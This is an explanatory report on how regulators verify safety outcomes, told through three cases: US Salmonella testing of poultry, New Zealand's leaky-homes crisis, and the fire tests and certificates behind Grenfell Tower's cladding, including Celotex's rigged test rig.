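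In December 2001 a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled the standard illegal. The Federal Meat Inspection Act lets the government act against meat that a company has "prepared, packed, or held" in insanitary conditions. Supreme argued that its plant was clean and that the *Salmonella* was already in the meat when it arrived. The judges agreed and ruled that the Act "cannot be used to regulate characteristics of the raw materials", as CIDRAP's *Appeals court invalidates USDA's Salmonella standard for meat* (2001) reports.

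The judges had found a weakness in the test. FSIS sampled only what left the plant, so the result depended on the plant's suppliers as well as its own work. Suppose 60% of the birds arriving at one plant carry *Salmonella*, and the plant halves that to 30%. It would probably still fail the broiler standard. Another plant could receive birds of which only 5% carry *Salmonella*, let it spread to 10%, and pass almost every time. A required log reduction avoids this problem because it compares the amount of bacteria before and after treatment.

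On the other hand, a person who eats the chicken is exposed to any bacteria on it, wherever they came from. A limit on the finished product also gives a plant a reason to buy from cleaner suppliers, and the ruling weakened that incentive. Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, criticises the court in *USDA/FSIS Would Rather Measure Salmonella Than Call It What It Is* for relying on the idea that consumers will kill the bacteria by cooking.

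The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which includes FSIS, lost the power to close a plant just for exceeding the limit, but it kept testing. Food Engineering's *USDA to continue testing for Salmonella* reports that two failed sets would now prompt an in-depth review of a plant's food safety systems. The agriculture secretary, Ann Veneman, said the department could still close a plant that broke the law in other ways. A failed set therefore became a reason to look for violations rather than a violation itself. The case was about beef, but the standards for poultry came from the same 1996 rule.

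### Public rankings and tighter limits

FSIS came to rely more on publicity. It now sorts poultry plants into three categories and posts the results, so a supermarket can look up a supplier. According to the trade magazine The National Provisioner, a Category 1 plant has stayed at or below half the maximum share of positive samples the standard allows in every 52-week period that ended in the last three months. A Category 2 plant has met the standard but gone above half the maximum, and a Category 3 plant has failed to meet the standard.

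The agency also tightened the limits. From July 2011 it allowed a broiler plant only 5 positives in 51 samples, and in 2016 it set new standards for chicken parts and ground poultry. FSIS's *Performance Standards Salmonella Verification Program for Raw Poultry Products* gives these maximums for a 52-week period:

| Product | Positives allowed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Whole broilers | 5 of 51 | 9.8% |
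| Chicken parts | 8 of 52 | 15.4% |
| Ground chicken | 13 of 52 | 25% |
| Whole turkeys | 4 of 56 | 7.1% |
| Ground turkey | 7 of 52 | 13.5% |

A broiler plant with a true Salmonella rate of 20% would have passed the old standard 79% of the time but would pass this one 4% of the time. The rankings are more sensitive to luck. A broiler plant needs two positives or fewer in 51 samples to stay in the Category 1 range, and a plant with a true rate of 5% would do so in only about 53% of 52-week periods.

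Missing data also matter when margins are this small. FSIS published revised rankings in its *Constituent Update* (2026) of 13 February after discovering that the database it uses for the rankings was missing more than 4,000 samples from June and July 2025, about 1,100 of them from routine poultry sampling.

### Less contamination, but how much less illness?

*Salmonella* became much less common on chicken after the 1996 reform. Food Safety News' *25 years later FSIS final rule on pathogen reduction* cites a 2012 study by Williams and Ebel, who found that contamination of broiler carcasses fell by 56% between 1995 and 2000. They estimated that broilers caused 190,000 fewer illnesses in 2000 than in 1995.

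According to WATTAgNet's *Will tougher Salmonella standards for poultry reduce human illness*, critics of tighter limits argued that contamination had fallen by about 60% without any change in the rate of human *Salmonella* infections. They concluded that a further cut would not help either. FSIS replied in 2011 that a rise in illness from one food could hide a fall from another.

The same thing seems to have happened again. Marler writes that the share of chicken samples that tested positive for Salmonella fell by more than half between 2017 and 2021, while the human illness rate "did not budge". He puts the number of human infections at roughly 1.35 million a year.

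Total food-borne *Salmonella* illness could stay flat even if illness from chicken fell substantially. PolicyRisk's *USDA Admits Defeat on Chicken Safety, Asks for Help* (2025), which summarises a USDA notice, attributes about 20% of food-borne *Salmonella* illness to chicken and just over 5% to turkey. Halving illness from chicken would therefore reduce the total by only about 10%, and a modest rise in illness from vegetables or eggs could cancel that out. The counts are also rough, since only one *Salmonella* illness in 29 enters the official records, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2026).

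Still, an improvement as large as Williams and Ebel's estimate should show up in the overall figures. Their 190,000 illnesses are about a seventh of Marler's annual total, so illness from other sources would have had to rise by a similar amount to hide the improvement. In 2016 FSIS expected its new limits for chicken parts, ground chicken and ground turkey to cut illness from those products by at least 30%. It is hard to tell from the overall figures whether anything like that happened. Food Safety Magazine reports that Michael Hansen of Consumer Reports, an American consumer group, says infections from poultry have risen steadily over the past decade.

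### What a positive sample leaves out

Part of the explanation may be that the performance standards don't measure how much Salmonella is on a bird. Each sample is recorded only as positive or negative, so a bird with a few bacteria counts the same as a bird with a million.

Suppose 20 of 100 birds are contaminated, 18 with 100 bacteria each and two with 100,000 each. Better washing clears ten of the lightly contaminated birds. The share of positives falls by half, from 20% to 10%, and the plant's ranking improves. But the total number of bacteria falls by only about 0.5%, from 201,800 to 200,800. If the heavily contaminated birds cause most of the illness, the better washing prevents very little of it.

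The risk also depends on the type of *Salmonella*. Scientists divide the bacteria into serotypes according to the molecules on the cell's surface, and some serotypes make people ill far more often than others. If a plant gets rid of a fairly harmless serotype while a dangerous one spreads, its test results can improve even as its chicken becomes more hazardous. In August 2026, sustainable farming advocates warned that the share of dangerous strains in US poultry was rising and that the bacteria were becoming more resistant to antibiotics, according to SEJ's *More Dangerous, Drug-Resistant Salmonella Rising In US Poultry* (2026).

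A yes-or-no test was the practical option for a national programme in 1996. FSIS laboratories began measuring the quantity of *Salmonella* in raw poultry rinses in August 2022, according to FSIS's *Proposed Regulatory Framework to Reduce Salmonella Illnesses Attributable to Poultry*. The agency had also begun tracking three serotypes, Enteritidis, Typhimurium and Infantis, as a measure of its own performance.

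### The 2024 proposal and its withdrawal

In August 2024 FSIS proposed to treat raw chicken and ground turkey as "adulterated", and so illegal to sell, if they contained both too much *Salmonella* and a serotype especially dangerous to people. CIDRAP's *USDA withdraws proposal to reduce Salmonella in poultry* gives the threshold as 10 colony-forming units (CFU, each roughly one live bacterium) per gram, although it says that either condition would be enough. Slaughter plants would also have had to monitor microbes with statistical methods that can show when a process is drifting.

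Declaring a product adulterated would have given FSIS back a direct way to keep contaminated poultry off the market, so the proposal reopened the legal question from *Supreme Beef*. *FSIS withdraws proposed Salmonella Framework* (Super, 2025), an article from the chicken industry's trade association, lists the agency's legal authority and the choice of levels and serotypes among the issues that drew the most comments. Pork producers, whom the proposal did not cover, also objected, questioning whether the proposal was scientifically valid and practical (AgWeb, *NPPC Raises Concern on USDA's Proposed Salmonella Regulation*).

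Marler argues that *Salmonella* already clearly qualifies as an adulterant under the poultry and meat inspection acts, which both define food as adulterated if it contains a harmful substance that "may render it injurious to health". In 2020 his firm petitioned FSIS, on behalf of victims and consumer groups, to ban 31 serotypes, 30 of which it took from a federal record of 42 years of laboratory-confirmed illness. The Consumer Federation of America argues that a plant that spends too little on safety rarely faces financial consequences, because so few illnesses are recorded and even fewer are traced to a particular product.

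FSIS received more than 7,000 comments on the proposal, by Marler's count, and withdrew it on 25 April 2025, under a new administration. The existing limits on how often inspectors find *Salmonella* remain the standard for most raw poultry.

### The separate rule for breaded stuffed chicken

Chicken cordon bleu and similar frozen products have a browned coating that can make them look cooked when the meat inside is raw. FSIS issued a separate determination for them in May 2024, *Salmonella Not Ready-To-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products*. It declared them adulterated if they contained *Salmonella* at 1 CFU per gram or more, and said it would test the raw chicken that goes into them. The determination remained in place after the wider proposal was withdrawn, but FSIS has not enforced it.

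The agency planned to start testing in May 2025, delayed the start to November 2025, and then postponed it indefinitely because of false positives. FSIS's *Delayed Verification Sampling of Not Ready-to-Eat Breaded Stuffed Chicken Products* (2025) cites a study by government scientists of the planned testing method. In that study, a sample that actually contained 0.9 CFU per gram had a 75% chance of a reading of 1 or more, and a sample with 0.5 had a 40% chance. FSIS said it could end up acting against legal products. It had never before enforced a numerical limit for *Salmonella* in raw poultry.

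Consumer Reports disputes this. In its *USDA Letter on NRTE Breaded Stuffed Chicken* (2026), sent in June, it points out that FSIS's 2024 decision named a commercial test kit as validated for the purpose. The letter attributes the false positives to a different method, and asks the agency to publish the data behind the kit's validation and any data showing that the kit is inaccurate. FSIS answered that it was reviewing the data, according to OFW Law's *June Food and Agriculture Regulatory Recap* (2026).

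A test that wrongly fails chicken at 0.5 CFU per gram 40% of the time is a serious problem for a manufacturer that obeys the law. But these errors do little harm to health, because they only remove chicken that is already close to the limit. A 100-gram portion contains about 90 bacteria at 0.9 CFU per gram and 100 at the limit. FSIS could reduce false positives by acting only on readings well above 1 CFU per gram, but it would then miss some products that are slightly over the limit. Without testing, it misses every product over the limit, including those far over.

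### A voluntary pilot

In June 2026 FSIS invited poultry plants to join a pilot in which they can measure *Salmonella* at several points on the production line, which the industry calls biomapping, or include a validated control step in their HACCP plans. Validation consists of scientific evidence that the step controls *Salmonella* under stated conditions and a demonstration that the plant can achieve the intended result, according to FSIS's *Constituent Update* (2026) of 10 July. Biomapping could answer the objection in *Supreme Beef*, because measurements along the line show how much contamination arrived with the birds.

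In the NCC Washington Report's *FSIS launches Salmonella biomapping pilot for poultry processing establishments* (2026), the chicken industry welcomed the pilot. Marler objects that plants get lighter regulation now, including permission to apply for less frequent sampling, in return for data that FSIS may never use to regulate. ProFood World reports that in August 2026 Mindy Brashears, the department's head of food safety, described plans to shift testing towards measuring how much Salmonella is present and finding the most dangerous serotypes. Food Safety Magazine describes the wider strategy, which includes a "Salmonella Gold Standard", as still in progress.

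The pilot also lets FSIS judge a plant on as little as 13 weeks of results instead of 52. That would reveal a deteriorating plant much sooner, but at about one sample a week, FSIS would have only 13 samples. If it kept the 9.8% limit for broilers, a plant could have at most one positive and still pass. A plant with a true rate of 20% would then pass 23% of the time, compared with 4% over a full year. A good plant with a true rate of 5% would fail 14% of the time instead of 4%.

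## New Zealand's leaky homes: a building code without a working check

In the 1990s, New Zealand's building inspectors had to decide whether a new kind of wall would keep out rain. They had nothing comparable to the laboratory test and limit on positive samples that American poultry inspectors have. Tens of thousands of homes leaked, and many of their timber frames rotted.

The rules they were applying came from the Building Act 1991. *Report of the Overview Group on the Weathertightness of Buildings* (Hunn, Bond and Kernohan, 2002) describes the previous system, in which 19 government departments administered rules under more than 30 Acts, on top of councils' own bylaws. Builders complained of high costs and had little scope to use cheaper methods. From January 1993, a single national Building Code stated the results that buildings had to achieve. For example, roofs and outside walls had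 to "prevent the penetration of water that could cause undue dampness" or damage.

A builder could follow an "acceptable solution", a published method that officials had to accept, or propose an "alternative solution". For an alternative, the official had to be "satisfied on reasonable grounds" that it would meet the Code. American meat plants can similarly follow FSIS's cooking tables or provide their own scientific proof, but they have an established way to produce that proof.

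Owners could also choose whether the local council or a private certifier did the checking. The Building Industry Authority, the national agency that oversaw the system, approved the private certifiers, and councils had to accept their certificates. May points out that the Act did not require anyone to inspect a building during construction.

### How the walls failed

In the mid-1990s, Mediterranean-style houses became popular. Layton's *Regulating the Building Industry* describes them as having balconies, no eaves and "monolithic" cladding, a continuous outer skin of fibre cement, stucco or plastered polystyrene. From 1995, builders often used untreated timber for the frames, and many left no drainage gap between the cladding and the frame.

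New Zealand's heavy rain often comes with wind, which drives water into cracks around windows and joints. The leaky homes had no gap behind the cladding to let this water drain away, so their untreated timber stayed wet and rotted. Older houses leaked too, but their eaves kept rain off the walls and water that got in could escape. Zuccollo and Hensen (2012), in *Weathertight buildings*, explain that builders and designers gave up these defences gradually, in separate decisions made for different reasons, and nobody foresaw the effect of losing them all.

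The Code's official method for checking the walls and windows of houses was nine lines long. Most of it referred readers to a standard weathertightness test, but officials usually relied on product appraisals instead. The Building Research Association of New Zealand (BRANZ) had issued about 26 appraisals for cladding systems. Hunn and colleagues, the three-person group that the Authority appointed in 2002 to investigate the leaks, knew of no specific water-penetration testing supporting the appraisals. The ones they reviewed did not mention the standard test.

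A typical BRANZ certificate stated that the product would meet the Code, or help to meet it, if builders designed, installed and maintained it as the certificate described. It did not establish whether ordinary builders could do so on a site with 50 subcontractors. Councils and certifiers rarely had the money or expertise to find out. The Authority ran a stricter accreditation scheme, but it had approved only 11 products, none of them cladding. Manufacturers saw no commercial reason to pay for accreditation when officials accepted BRANZ certificates.

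Inspection did not make up for the missing validation. The best time to check a wall is just before the cladding covers the flashings, the strips that direct water away from joints. Hunn and colleagues found little evidence that inspectors routinely checked walls at this stage, and several people told them that inspection fees were too low to pay for these checks. Some councils judged their staff by how many consents they issued in the shortest time. Others promoted self-inspection by contractors they trusted.

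### Choosing a lenient certifier

May argues that competition made this worse. A developer could build where the council was accommodating, then choose between that council and a private certifier. He calls the result a "race to the bottom" in approval standards. A certifier who insisted on opening up a wall risked losing the developer's next job. The future buyer would have benefited from the inspection but was not the client. Private auditors of AI developers would face the same conflict if those companies chose and paid them.

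Members of a parliamentary inquiry heard allegations that "unscrupulous" developers had pressured certifiers to pass substandard work, Mold reported in the New Zealand Herald. They also heard that certifiers had handed problem projects over to councils, which were legally required to take them.

It is less clear that private certifiers did worse than councils. Hunn and colleagues heard similar complaints about both, and most people they interviewed liked having the choice. Councils also had a reason to be lenient, because local politicians wanted developers to invest in the area. Abolishing private certifiers would have removed one conflict of interest but not given council inspectors a reliable way to tell whether a wall would leak.

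### Damage nobody could see

Hunn and colleagues saw frames that had largely rotted within two years of construction, but the cladding hid the damage. Owners who discovered the damage had reason to keep quiet, because publicity could lower the value of their homes. Builders feared having to pay for repairs, and many legal settlements were confidential.

Meanwhile, councils approved about 22,500 new homes a year between 1997 and 2001, and about 41% of new homes had monolithic cladding. Each year of delay therefore added roughly 9,200 homes with this cladding, although not all of them would leak.

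Mumford (2011), in *Best Practice Regulation*, describes the new system as an experiment without a robust way to learn from the results. Apparently nobody formally assessed the risks of monolithic cladding or systematically monitored how it performed on real houses. Opposition MPs said the Authority had received a warning as early as 1995. Its chairman later apologised to the responsible minister for not telling him until April 2002, according to Scoop's *Government strengthens BIA, welcomes Hunn report*. The minister accepted that any earlier information would have been anecdotal. But a regulator that waits for firm evidence will usually act late when a fault is this slow to appear.

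### How many homes, and how much money

In 2002 Hunn and colleagues estimated that repairs to apartments built over the previous decade would cost NZ$120 million to $240 million. They assumed that half of the apartments with monolithic cladding needed repairs, at $20,000 each.

The accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers produced a much larger estimate for the government in 2009. It estimated that 22,000 to 89,000 of all the homes built between 1992 and 2008 were affected, with a "consensus" figure of 42,000. Repairs to those 42,000, together with legal and other costs, would come to $11.3 billion in 2008 dollars. An expert panel preferred the figure of 89,000 homes and put the cost at almost $23 billion, but officials thought this was probably too high, according to Building Today's *Weathertightness*.

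The consensus estimate works out to about $269,000 per home, more than 13 times what Hunn and colleagues had assumed for an apartment. The higher cost per home accounts for more of the increase in the total than the larger number of homes does.

### What the inquiries found

Hunn and colleagues judged the Act "fundamentally sound" and found that most people in the industry did not want the old rules back. But they thought the Act gave too little weight to keeping out the weather. The objective of the Code's moisture clause was to protect people from illness and injury, with no mention of protecting the building. The reviewers recommended more detailed acceptable solutions for moisture and durability, and a proper procedure for approving alternatives.

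The parliamentary committee made 63 recommendations in 2003. The NZ Herald reported that it found a "systemic failure of the building industry" and blamed this partly on the lack of a "backstop" of prescriptive how-to standards. But it too opposed a return to a prescriptive system, and it asked the government to decide whether to keep private certifiers.

George Hawkins, the minister responsible, found some reassurance in the Hunn report. He said that no building that complied with the Code had yet leaked, according to Scoop's *Building report 'sobering' says Minister* (2002). This is close to true by definition, because the Code required walls to keep out damaging water, so a wall that let it in had never complied. Hawkins added that the difficulty was determining whether a building complied. An inspector needed to know that before the wall leaked.

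### Would prescriptive rules have prevented it?

May thinks the leaks would probably have happened under the old rules too, because similar cladding leaked in Vancouver and parts of the United States under more prescriptive codes. He mainly faults New Zealand's system for letting the problem grow into a crisis, and thinks a prescriptive system would very likely have caught the problem earlier.

Vancouver's experience supports the first half of this argument better than the second. Hunn and colleagues cite a report that developers built 800 low-rise apartment complexes there between 1980 and 1995 and that more than half of them leaked. The report put the number of affected homes at 50,000 and the repair cost at C$35,000 to C$40,000 per home. The city tried new code guidelines, which failed, and three years later, in January 1996, it imposed a moratorium on most construction with one common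 type of cladding. The first guidelines therefore came up to 13 years after the first of these buildings, and the moratorium up to 16 years after. New Zealand took nine years from the start of its new Code to the Hunn inquiry. The earliest Vancouver buildings may not have had the same faults, but the comparison gives little reason to think that prescriptive codes catch leaks sooner.

Mumford gives a better reason to think so. Under New Zealand's old system, committees of technical experts and community representatives decided on changes to the building standards, and most of the changes were small. The 1991 Act left the decision on each new design to local officials, certifiers, designers and builders, who often lacked the expertise to make it. A national committee might still have approved the cladding, but it would have had only one decision to reconsider when reports of leaks came in.

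New Zealand could also have learned from Vancouver's experience. Its own boom in monolithic cladding was just beginning at the time of the moratorium, but the Authority did not appoint the Hunn group for another six years. At 9,200 homes a year, builders would have put up about 55,000 more homes with these walls in that time.

Layton even suggests that the 1991 Act may have been worth it despite the leaks. He assumes that the old system would have taken three years to catch the problem, so he subtracts the repair costs for those years. He also converts to 1991 prices and discounts future repairs at 8% a year. These and other adjustments reduce the $11.3 billion to about $1.4 billion. Builders put up $77.4 billion worth of buildings between 1993 and 2005, so the Act would have paid for itself if greater freedom raised productivity by about 1.8%.

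That threshold is too low because Layton discounts the repairs but not the buildings. Discounting both raises it to more than 3%. The result also depends heavily on the assumed three years. If the old system had been as slow as Vancouver's, most of the damage would have happened anyway, and the Act's benefits would have had much less additional damage to offset. Layton does not estimate how much productivity improved, so his calculation shows only that a net benefit is possible.

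### Who paid

New Zealand's liability rule let an owner recover the whole cost of a defect from any one of the parties responsible, but many of those parties no longer existed. To avoid claims, some developers had liquidated their companies as soon as they finished a project. Private certifiers needed insurance to keep their approval, so when insurers withdrew from the market, many certifiers had to stop work, including the second-largest firm in Auckland.

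Councils could not disappear, and they could raise money from local property taxes. Layton writes that they were often the "last person standing". The government later agreed to pay 25% of an eligible owner's approved repair costs if the council paid another 25%. In return, the owner gave up the right to sue either of them. The owner still had to pay the remaining half or try to recover it from someone else. According to the NZ Herald, about 9,000 homes had already passed the ten-year limit on legal claims by the time of the 2009 estimate, so their owners had to pay for all the repairs themselves.

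The Building Industry Commission, which designed the 1991 reform, foresaw part of this problem. Zuccollo and Hensen note that the Commission recommended a guarantee body like one that had operated until 1987. But the Act did not include a mechanism for dealing with large losses.

### The 2004 Act and the reforms under way

The Building Act 2004 kept the performance-based approach but made it more cautious. Any organisation that approves building work must now be accredited, which involves an outside assessment of its skills, resources and procedures. Private firms may apply, but Layton counted 69 councils and no private firms registered by about 2011, so the competition between certifiers had ended. The government expected its reforms to add about 3% to the cost of a new house, according to Good Returns' *Govt announces building law changes* (2003). The reforms did not end the leaks, and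 BRANZ (2020) cites several studies that found weathertightness problems in houses less than ten years old.

In August 2025 the government decided to change who pays. Its Building Amendment Bill, which had its first reading in July 2026, would make each party liable only for its own share of a defect. Suppose repairs cost $300,000 and a court finds the builder 80% responsible and the council 20%. If the builder has gone out of business, the council currently pays the full $300,000. Under the Bill it would pay $60,000, and the owner would need another source for the remaining $240,000.

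That source is supposed to be insurance. According to MBIE's *Building Amendment Bill introduced to support faster, fairer building system* (2026), a notice from the ministry in charge, the Bill would require warranties for new homes and for major renovations worth over $100,000. Building designers would need professional indemnity insurance. The ministry's list of main changes does not include allowing builders to certify their own work. The ministry gave 15 November 2026 as the deadline for public submissions. The government expects the new liability rules to take effect in 2027, according to Building Performance's *Proportionate liability* (2025).

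An insurer that has to pay for leaks has a good reason to check builders carefully, and councils will have less reason to do so once their liability shrinks. But insurers need a way to tell a sound wall from a bad one. Zuccollo and Hensen report that, according to officials, private insurers avoided comprehensive home warranties in 2011 because they had too little information about the risk, the period of cover was long and the law changed frequently.

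## Cladding in England: fire tests that did not show how buildings burn

England had established fire tests for cladding, and manufacturers used them, but on 14 June 2017 a fire in one flat spread up the recently fitted cladding of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. It was the worst residential fire in the UK since the Second World War, according to Specification Online's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry publishes damning Phase 2 report* (2024). The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) examines the tests, certificates and sales documents for the products used in the wall that burned.

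### From "adequately" to a pass mark

The Building Regulations 1985 cut the rules for England and Wales from 306 pages to 25 and replaced technical specifications with required results. Under requirement B4(1), external walls must "adequately resist the spread of fire over the walls", taking into account the building's height, use and position. The resistance needed depends partly on the escape plan. If residents of other flats are supposed to stay put, a fire must not spread significantly beyond the flat where it began. If everyone is supposed to leave, some spread is tolerable as long as people can get out.

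The government explained how to comply in a guidance document, Approved Document B. By 2017 the document gave designers of walls over 18 metres high two main routes. They could use materials that had reached certain classes in product tests, or show that the whole wall had passed a large-scale fire test. The guidance was optional, and following it did not guarantee compliance, but the Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that many people in the industry treated it as the law.

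The guidance set the standard for the outer surface as "Class 0" in British tests or Class B in European ones. Class 0 rested mainly on two small tests of indoor wall linings. The first grew out of wartime research on incendiary bombs and measures how far flames spread sideways along a board. The second represents a fire growing inside a room. Both sample holders cover the edges of the board, so a thin skin that doesn't burn can shield a core that does. The first test applies at most 32.5 kilowatts of heat per square metre, while a fire in an external wall can produce 120. No witness could explain to the Grenfell Tower Inquiry how tests of indoor linings had become the standard for the outside of towers.

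The large-scale test, BS 8414, is more realistic. Testers build a complete wall on a tall rig and light a stack of timber at the bottom to imitate flames coming out of a window. A guide called BR 135 sets the pass criteria, mainly that the temperature two storeys above the fire must not exceed 600°C in the first 15 minutes.

Nobody could explain the basis for that criterion either. Some laminate panels don't reach their highest temperature until about 30 minutes into the test. BR 135 also has no criterion for panels that crack or fall off. A wall can stay within the limits while fire spreads far enough to endanger people who have stayed in their flats. The inquiry concluded that a failed test is good evidence that a wall does not meet B4(1), but that a pass does not show that it does.

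A manufacturer also needed only one pass. By the calculation behind the 3/n rule, a single pass rules out only failure rates above 95%, with 95% confidence. Engineers could learn more from a single fire by studying how it spread, but BS 8414's temperature readings show little about how fast the flames moved or whether they would die out. A manufacturer could also retest after a failure, and a wall with a 30% chance of passing each test has a 66% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

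### One product, from test rig to tower

Celotex made a plastic foam insulation called FR5000 and wanted to sell it for buildings over 18 metres, where architects were already using a rival foam, Kingspan K15. Because FR5000 burns, Celotex needed a pass in the BS 8414 fire test. In November 2013 its product manager told a colleague that FR5000 shouldn't realistically go behind most cladding panels, because "in the event of a fire it will burn".

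Celotex estimated that its chance of passing the fire test was under 50% with ordinary aluminium composite panels and 80% with panels that barely burn. It chose the safer panels, but in February 2014 the wall failed the test when flames went over the top of the rig after 26 minutes.

For a second test in May, Celotex used thicker outer panels. It also added boards of magnesium oxide, which does not burn, at the top of the rig and around the sensors whose readings would determine the result. It covered these boards with thinner panels to keep the surface nearly level, and this time the wall passed.

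The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a former government laboratory, ran both tests and left the extra boards out of its report. Its technician denied knowing about them, but the inquiry concluded that he did know and had left them out to help Celotex. He had signed for the thinner panels, and his head camera had recorded him talking about "changing two things at the same time". Two colleagues reviewed the report without asking about a photograph that showed the boards. Celotex asked BRE to remove the photograph, then decided not to insist in case BRE corrected the text as well. Celotex had rigged the specimen, whereas Volkswagen built diesel cars that behaved differently during a test.

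In August 2014 Celotex launched the same foam under a new name, RS5000, as "acceptable for use in buildings above 18m in height". The small print limited the test result to the listed components, but the list omitted the extra boards. Even an architect who copied the list exactly would have specified a wall that nobody had tested.

Celotex then got a certificate from Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents council building inspectors. LABC advertised its certificates as a "fast track", because councils would not have to repeat its assessment. Its assessor drafted the RS5000 certificate before he had seen BRE's classification report, and he copied the key sentence, with its typing error, from a Celotex email. Six days after LABC issued the certificate, Celotex sent it to Harley, the cladding contractor for Grenfell Tower. That November LABC drafted a stricter version that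 required a wall to match the tested one. Celotex asked LABC to restore the old wording, and LABC did not issue a corrected certificate until September 2015, long after the first orders for Grenfell.

| Part of the wall | Rig that passed in May 2014 | Celotex's published list | Grenfell Tower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer panels | 12mm fibre cement, with 8mm panels at two levels | 12mm fibre cement | Aluminium with a 3mm polyethylene core |
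| Extra boards | 6mm magnesium oxide at two levels | None | None |
| Insulation | Celotex foam | Celotex foam | Mostly Celotex foam |
| Wall behind | Steel frame and non-combustible board | Steel frame and non-combustible board | Concrete |

The May test did not cover Grenfell because the tower had different outer panels, which contained polyethylene, a fuel. Anyone could see this without knowing about the hidden boards, and a report that disclosed them would not have supported this wall either.

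One checker, a private company called NHBC that inspects and insures new homes, suspected that Celotex had over-engineered the rig, although NHBC did not know about the magnesium oxide. By January 2015 it was refusing to accept the test data, and it later rejected RS5000 that a builder had already installed on a tower in Deptford. But the local council, not NHBC, was responsible for building control at Grenfell. A Celotex sales presentation divided customers into three tiers, which the inquiry took to mean that customers who knew less about the rules would be easier to sell to.

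### The panels and the government

The aluminium panels were the main reason the fire spread so fast. Their manufacturer, Arconic, had a Class 0 result from 1997 for an earlier panel with a different core and coating. In 2006 its UK sales representative warned senior colleagues that the company was giving customers certificates that did not apply to the products they were buying.

A contractor could rivet the panels flat or fold them into "cassettes" that hang on rails, as at Grenfell. The choice makes a big difference in a fire, because it affects how much of the core the flames can reach. The inquiry found that from 2005 Arconic deliberately concealed how dangerous the cassettes were. The British Board of Agrément, a private certification body, issued a certificate for the panels in 2008. Arconic sent the certificate to Harley in 2014 to support the panels' use on the tower.

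The inquiry criticised the certifiers for failing to check that their certificates were accurate and based on test evidence. According to Specification Online's *Governments, construction industry and fire service all to blame for Grenfell disaster* (2024), it also blamed the UK Accreditation Service, which was supposed to supervise them. As with New Zealand's private certifiers, the firms that wanted approval were the paying clients. The inquiry found that BRE had grown too close to its clients and had put its finances ahead of its scientific independence.

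A BRE scientist concluded in 1994 that the Class 0 tests did not reflect the hazards of cladding. In 2001 BRE tested a wall with polyethylene-cored panels for the housing department, and the wall burned violently. The department neither published the result nor tightened the guidance. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry found that ministers and officials had many opportunities to drop Class 0.

The move to rules that set required results may have made it easier for officials to neglect the old tests. Once those tests were no longer compulsory, a manufacturer whose product failed one could look for another way to show compliance, so officials had less reason to keep the tests up to date.

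The BS 8414 test could have ruled out the Grenfell wall, but no one used it for that purpose. A few weeks after the fire, the government had BRE test the same types of panel and foam together, and flames reached the top of the rig in less than ten minutes.

### Desktop studies

A desktop study is an expert's written opinion on whether an untested wall would pass, based on tests of similar walls. BRE told Celotex in 2013 that using these studies was "fairly standard practice". Builders combine so many panels, insulation boards, fixings and fire barriers that they can't burn a full-size sample of every wall. Some substitutions are easy to defend, such as replacing a part that burns with a similar one that does not. Because no building exactly matches a test rig, somebody always has to judge whether the test result applies to the building.

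Cider mills can rely on another firm's challenge study because heat kills bacteria at a regular rate, but the inquiry's experts found no model that could accurately predict whether a burning wall would go out once the original fire had died down. A small change in materials or fixings can determine whether it does. An expert who extrapolates from one wall to another therefore has much weaker evidence than a cider mill has, and often has a client who wants a particular answer.

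The study is also only as reliable as the test report it uses. In 2015 Celotex paid the testing company Exova to assess four common types of wall, and gave it the BRE report without mentioning the hidden boards. Exova concluded that RS5000 would pass behind brick, terracotta and non-combustible cladding, but would not conclude this for Class 0 aluminium panels, the type closest to Grenfell's. NHBC objected that the study was too general and did not properly account for much of the outer cladding catching fire in the original test. Celotex kept selling RS5000 and did no more large-scale tests before the Grenfell fire.

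In 2018 the government tightened its guidance on desktop studies, and in 2019 the British Standards Institution published a standard for applying BS 8414 results to other walls. These limits address careless extrapolation but do not help an expert who has an incomplete test report.

### The ban and the gateways

In December 2018 the government banned most combustible materials from the external walls of new residential buildings with a floor at least 18 metres above the ground. The ban also covers hospitals, care homes and student housing. Materials must reach one of the top two European classes, A1 or A2, with exceptions for parts such as seals and window frames. In 2022 the government extended the ban to hotels and banned polyethylene-cored metal panels on new buildings of any height.

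The A2 class relies partly on a European test that the inquiry thought was of little help in predicting how a whole wall will burn. But a product must also pass either a test of whether it burns at all or a test of how much heat it can release. The polyethylene in Grenfell's cladding would fail both. The ban removes most of the fuel, so nobody has to predict how flames will spread.

For other fire risks, the law still requires a result, but the Building Safety Act 2022 changed who checks it. The developer of a residential tower of at least 18 metres or seven storeys can no longer choose its own inspector and must pass three "gateways". The first covers fire safety at the planning stage. At the second, the Building Safety Regulator must approve the design before work starts. At the third, the regulator must approve the finished building before anyone moves in.

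The regulator was supposed to decide on new buildings at gateway two within 12 weeks, but in 2025 many applicants waited more than six months. By June 2026 it was approving new homes faster than developers were applying to build them and had decided on schemes for nearly 15,000 homes in 12 weeks, according to Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026).

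Repairs to existing cladding were still slow. Loc (2026), in *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow*, reported in October that approvals were taking 33 weeks and that the number of blocks officials were monitoring for possible repairs had risen by 12% since January, to 4,697. Some of that rise may come from better detection, but slow approvals leave residents of buildings with dangerous cladding at risk for longer. The delays also affect buildings damaged by fire or flood. Simmons (2026), in *Gateway Two delays drive up costs and prolong insurance claims*, points out that insurers have to pay for temporary housing and lost rent for longer.

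A bill introduced in October 2026 would create criminal penalties for obstructing cladding repairs (Law360's *UK Introduces Legislation To Speed Unsafe Cladding Repairs*). Lawyers expect it to put more pressure on owners but not to remove some of the biggest practical causes of delay (Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist*). In December the government opened an independent review of the whole building safety system, led by Jennifer Rubin (EconoTimes' *UK Opens Building Safety Review as Housing Delivery Faces Scrutiny*, 2026).

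Approval times do not show whether the regulator is catching dangerous designs. Inside Housing's *How building safety managers can navigate Gateway 3 smoothly* describes the final gateway as a test of record-keeping. Good records can show that a builder installed the approved wall, which would expose a late switch to cheaper panels. But they can't reveal a rigged fire test like the one for RS5000, which had a test report, a classification report and a certificate.

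### Fixed rules or better checks

The best argument for fixed rules is that people can follow them. Celotex's market research found that nobody understood the requirements of the BS 8414 test, and the inquiry thought that interpreting the test's results took more skill than many construction professionals had. An inspector needs far less expertise to confirm that a panel is class A2, and a salesman has less room to argue.

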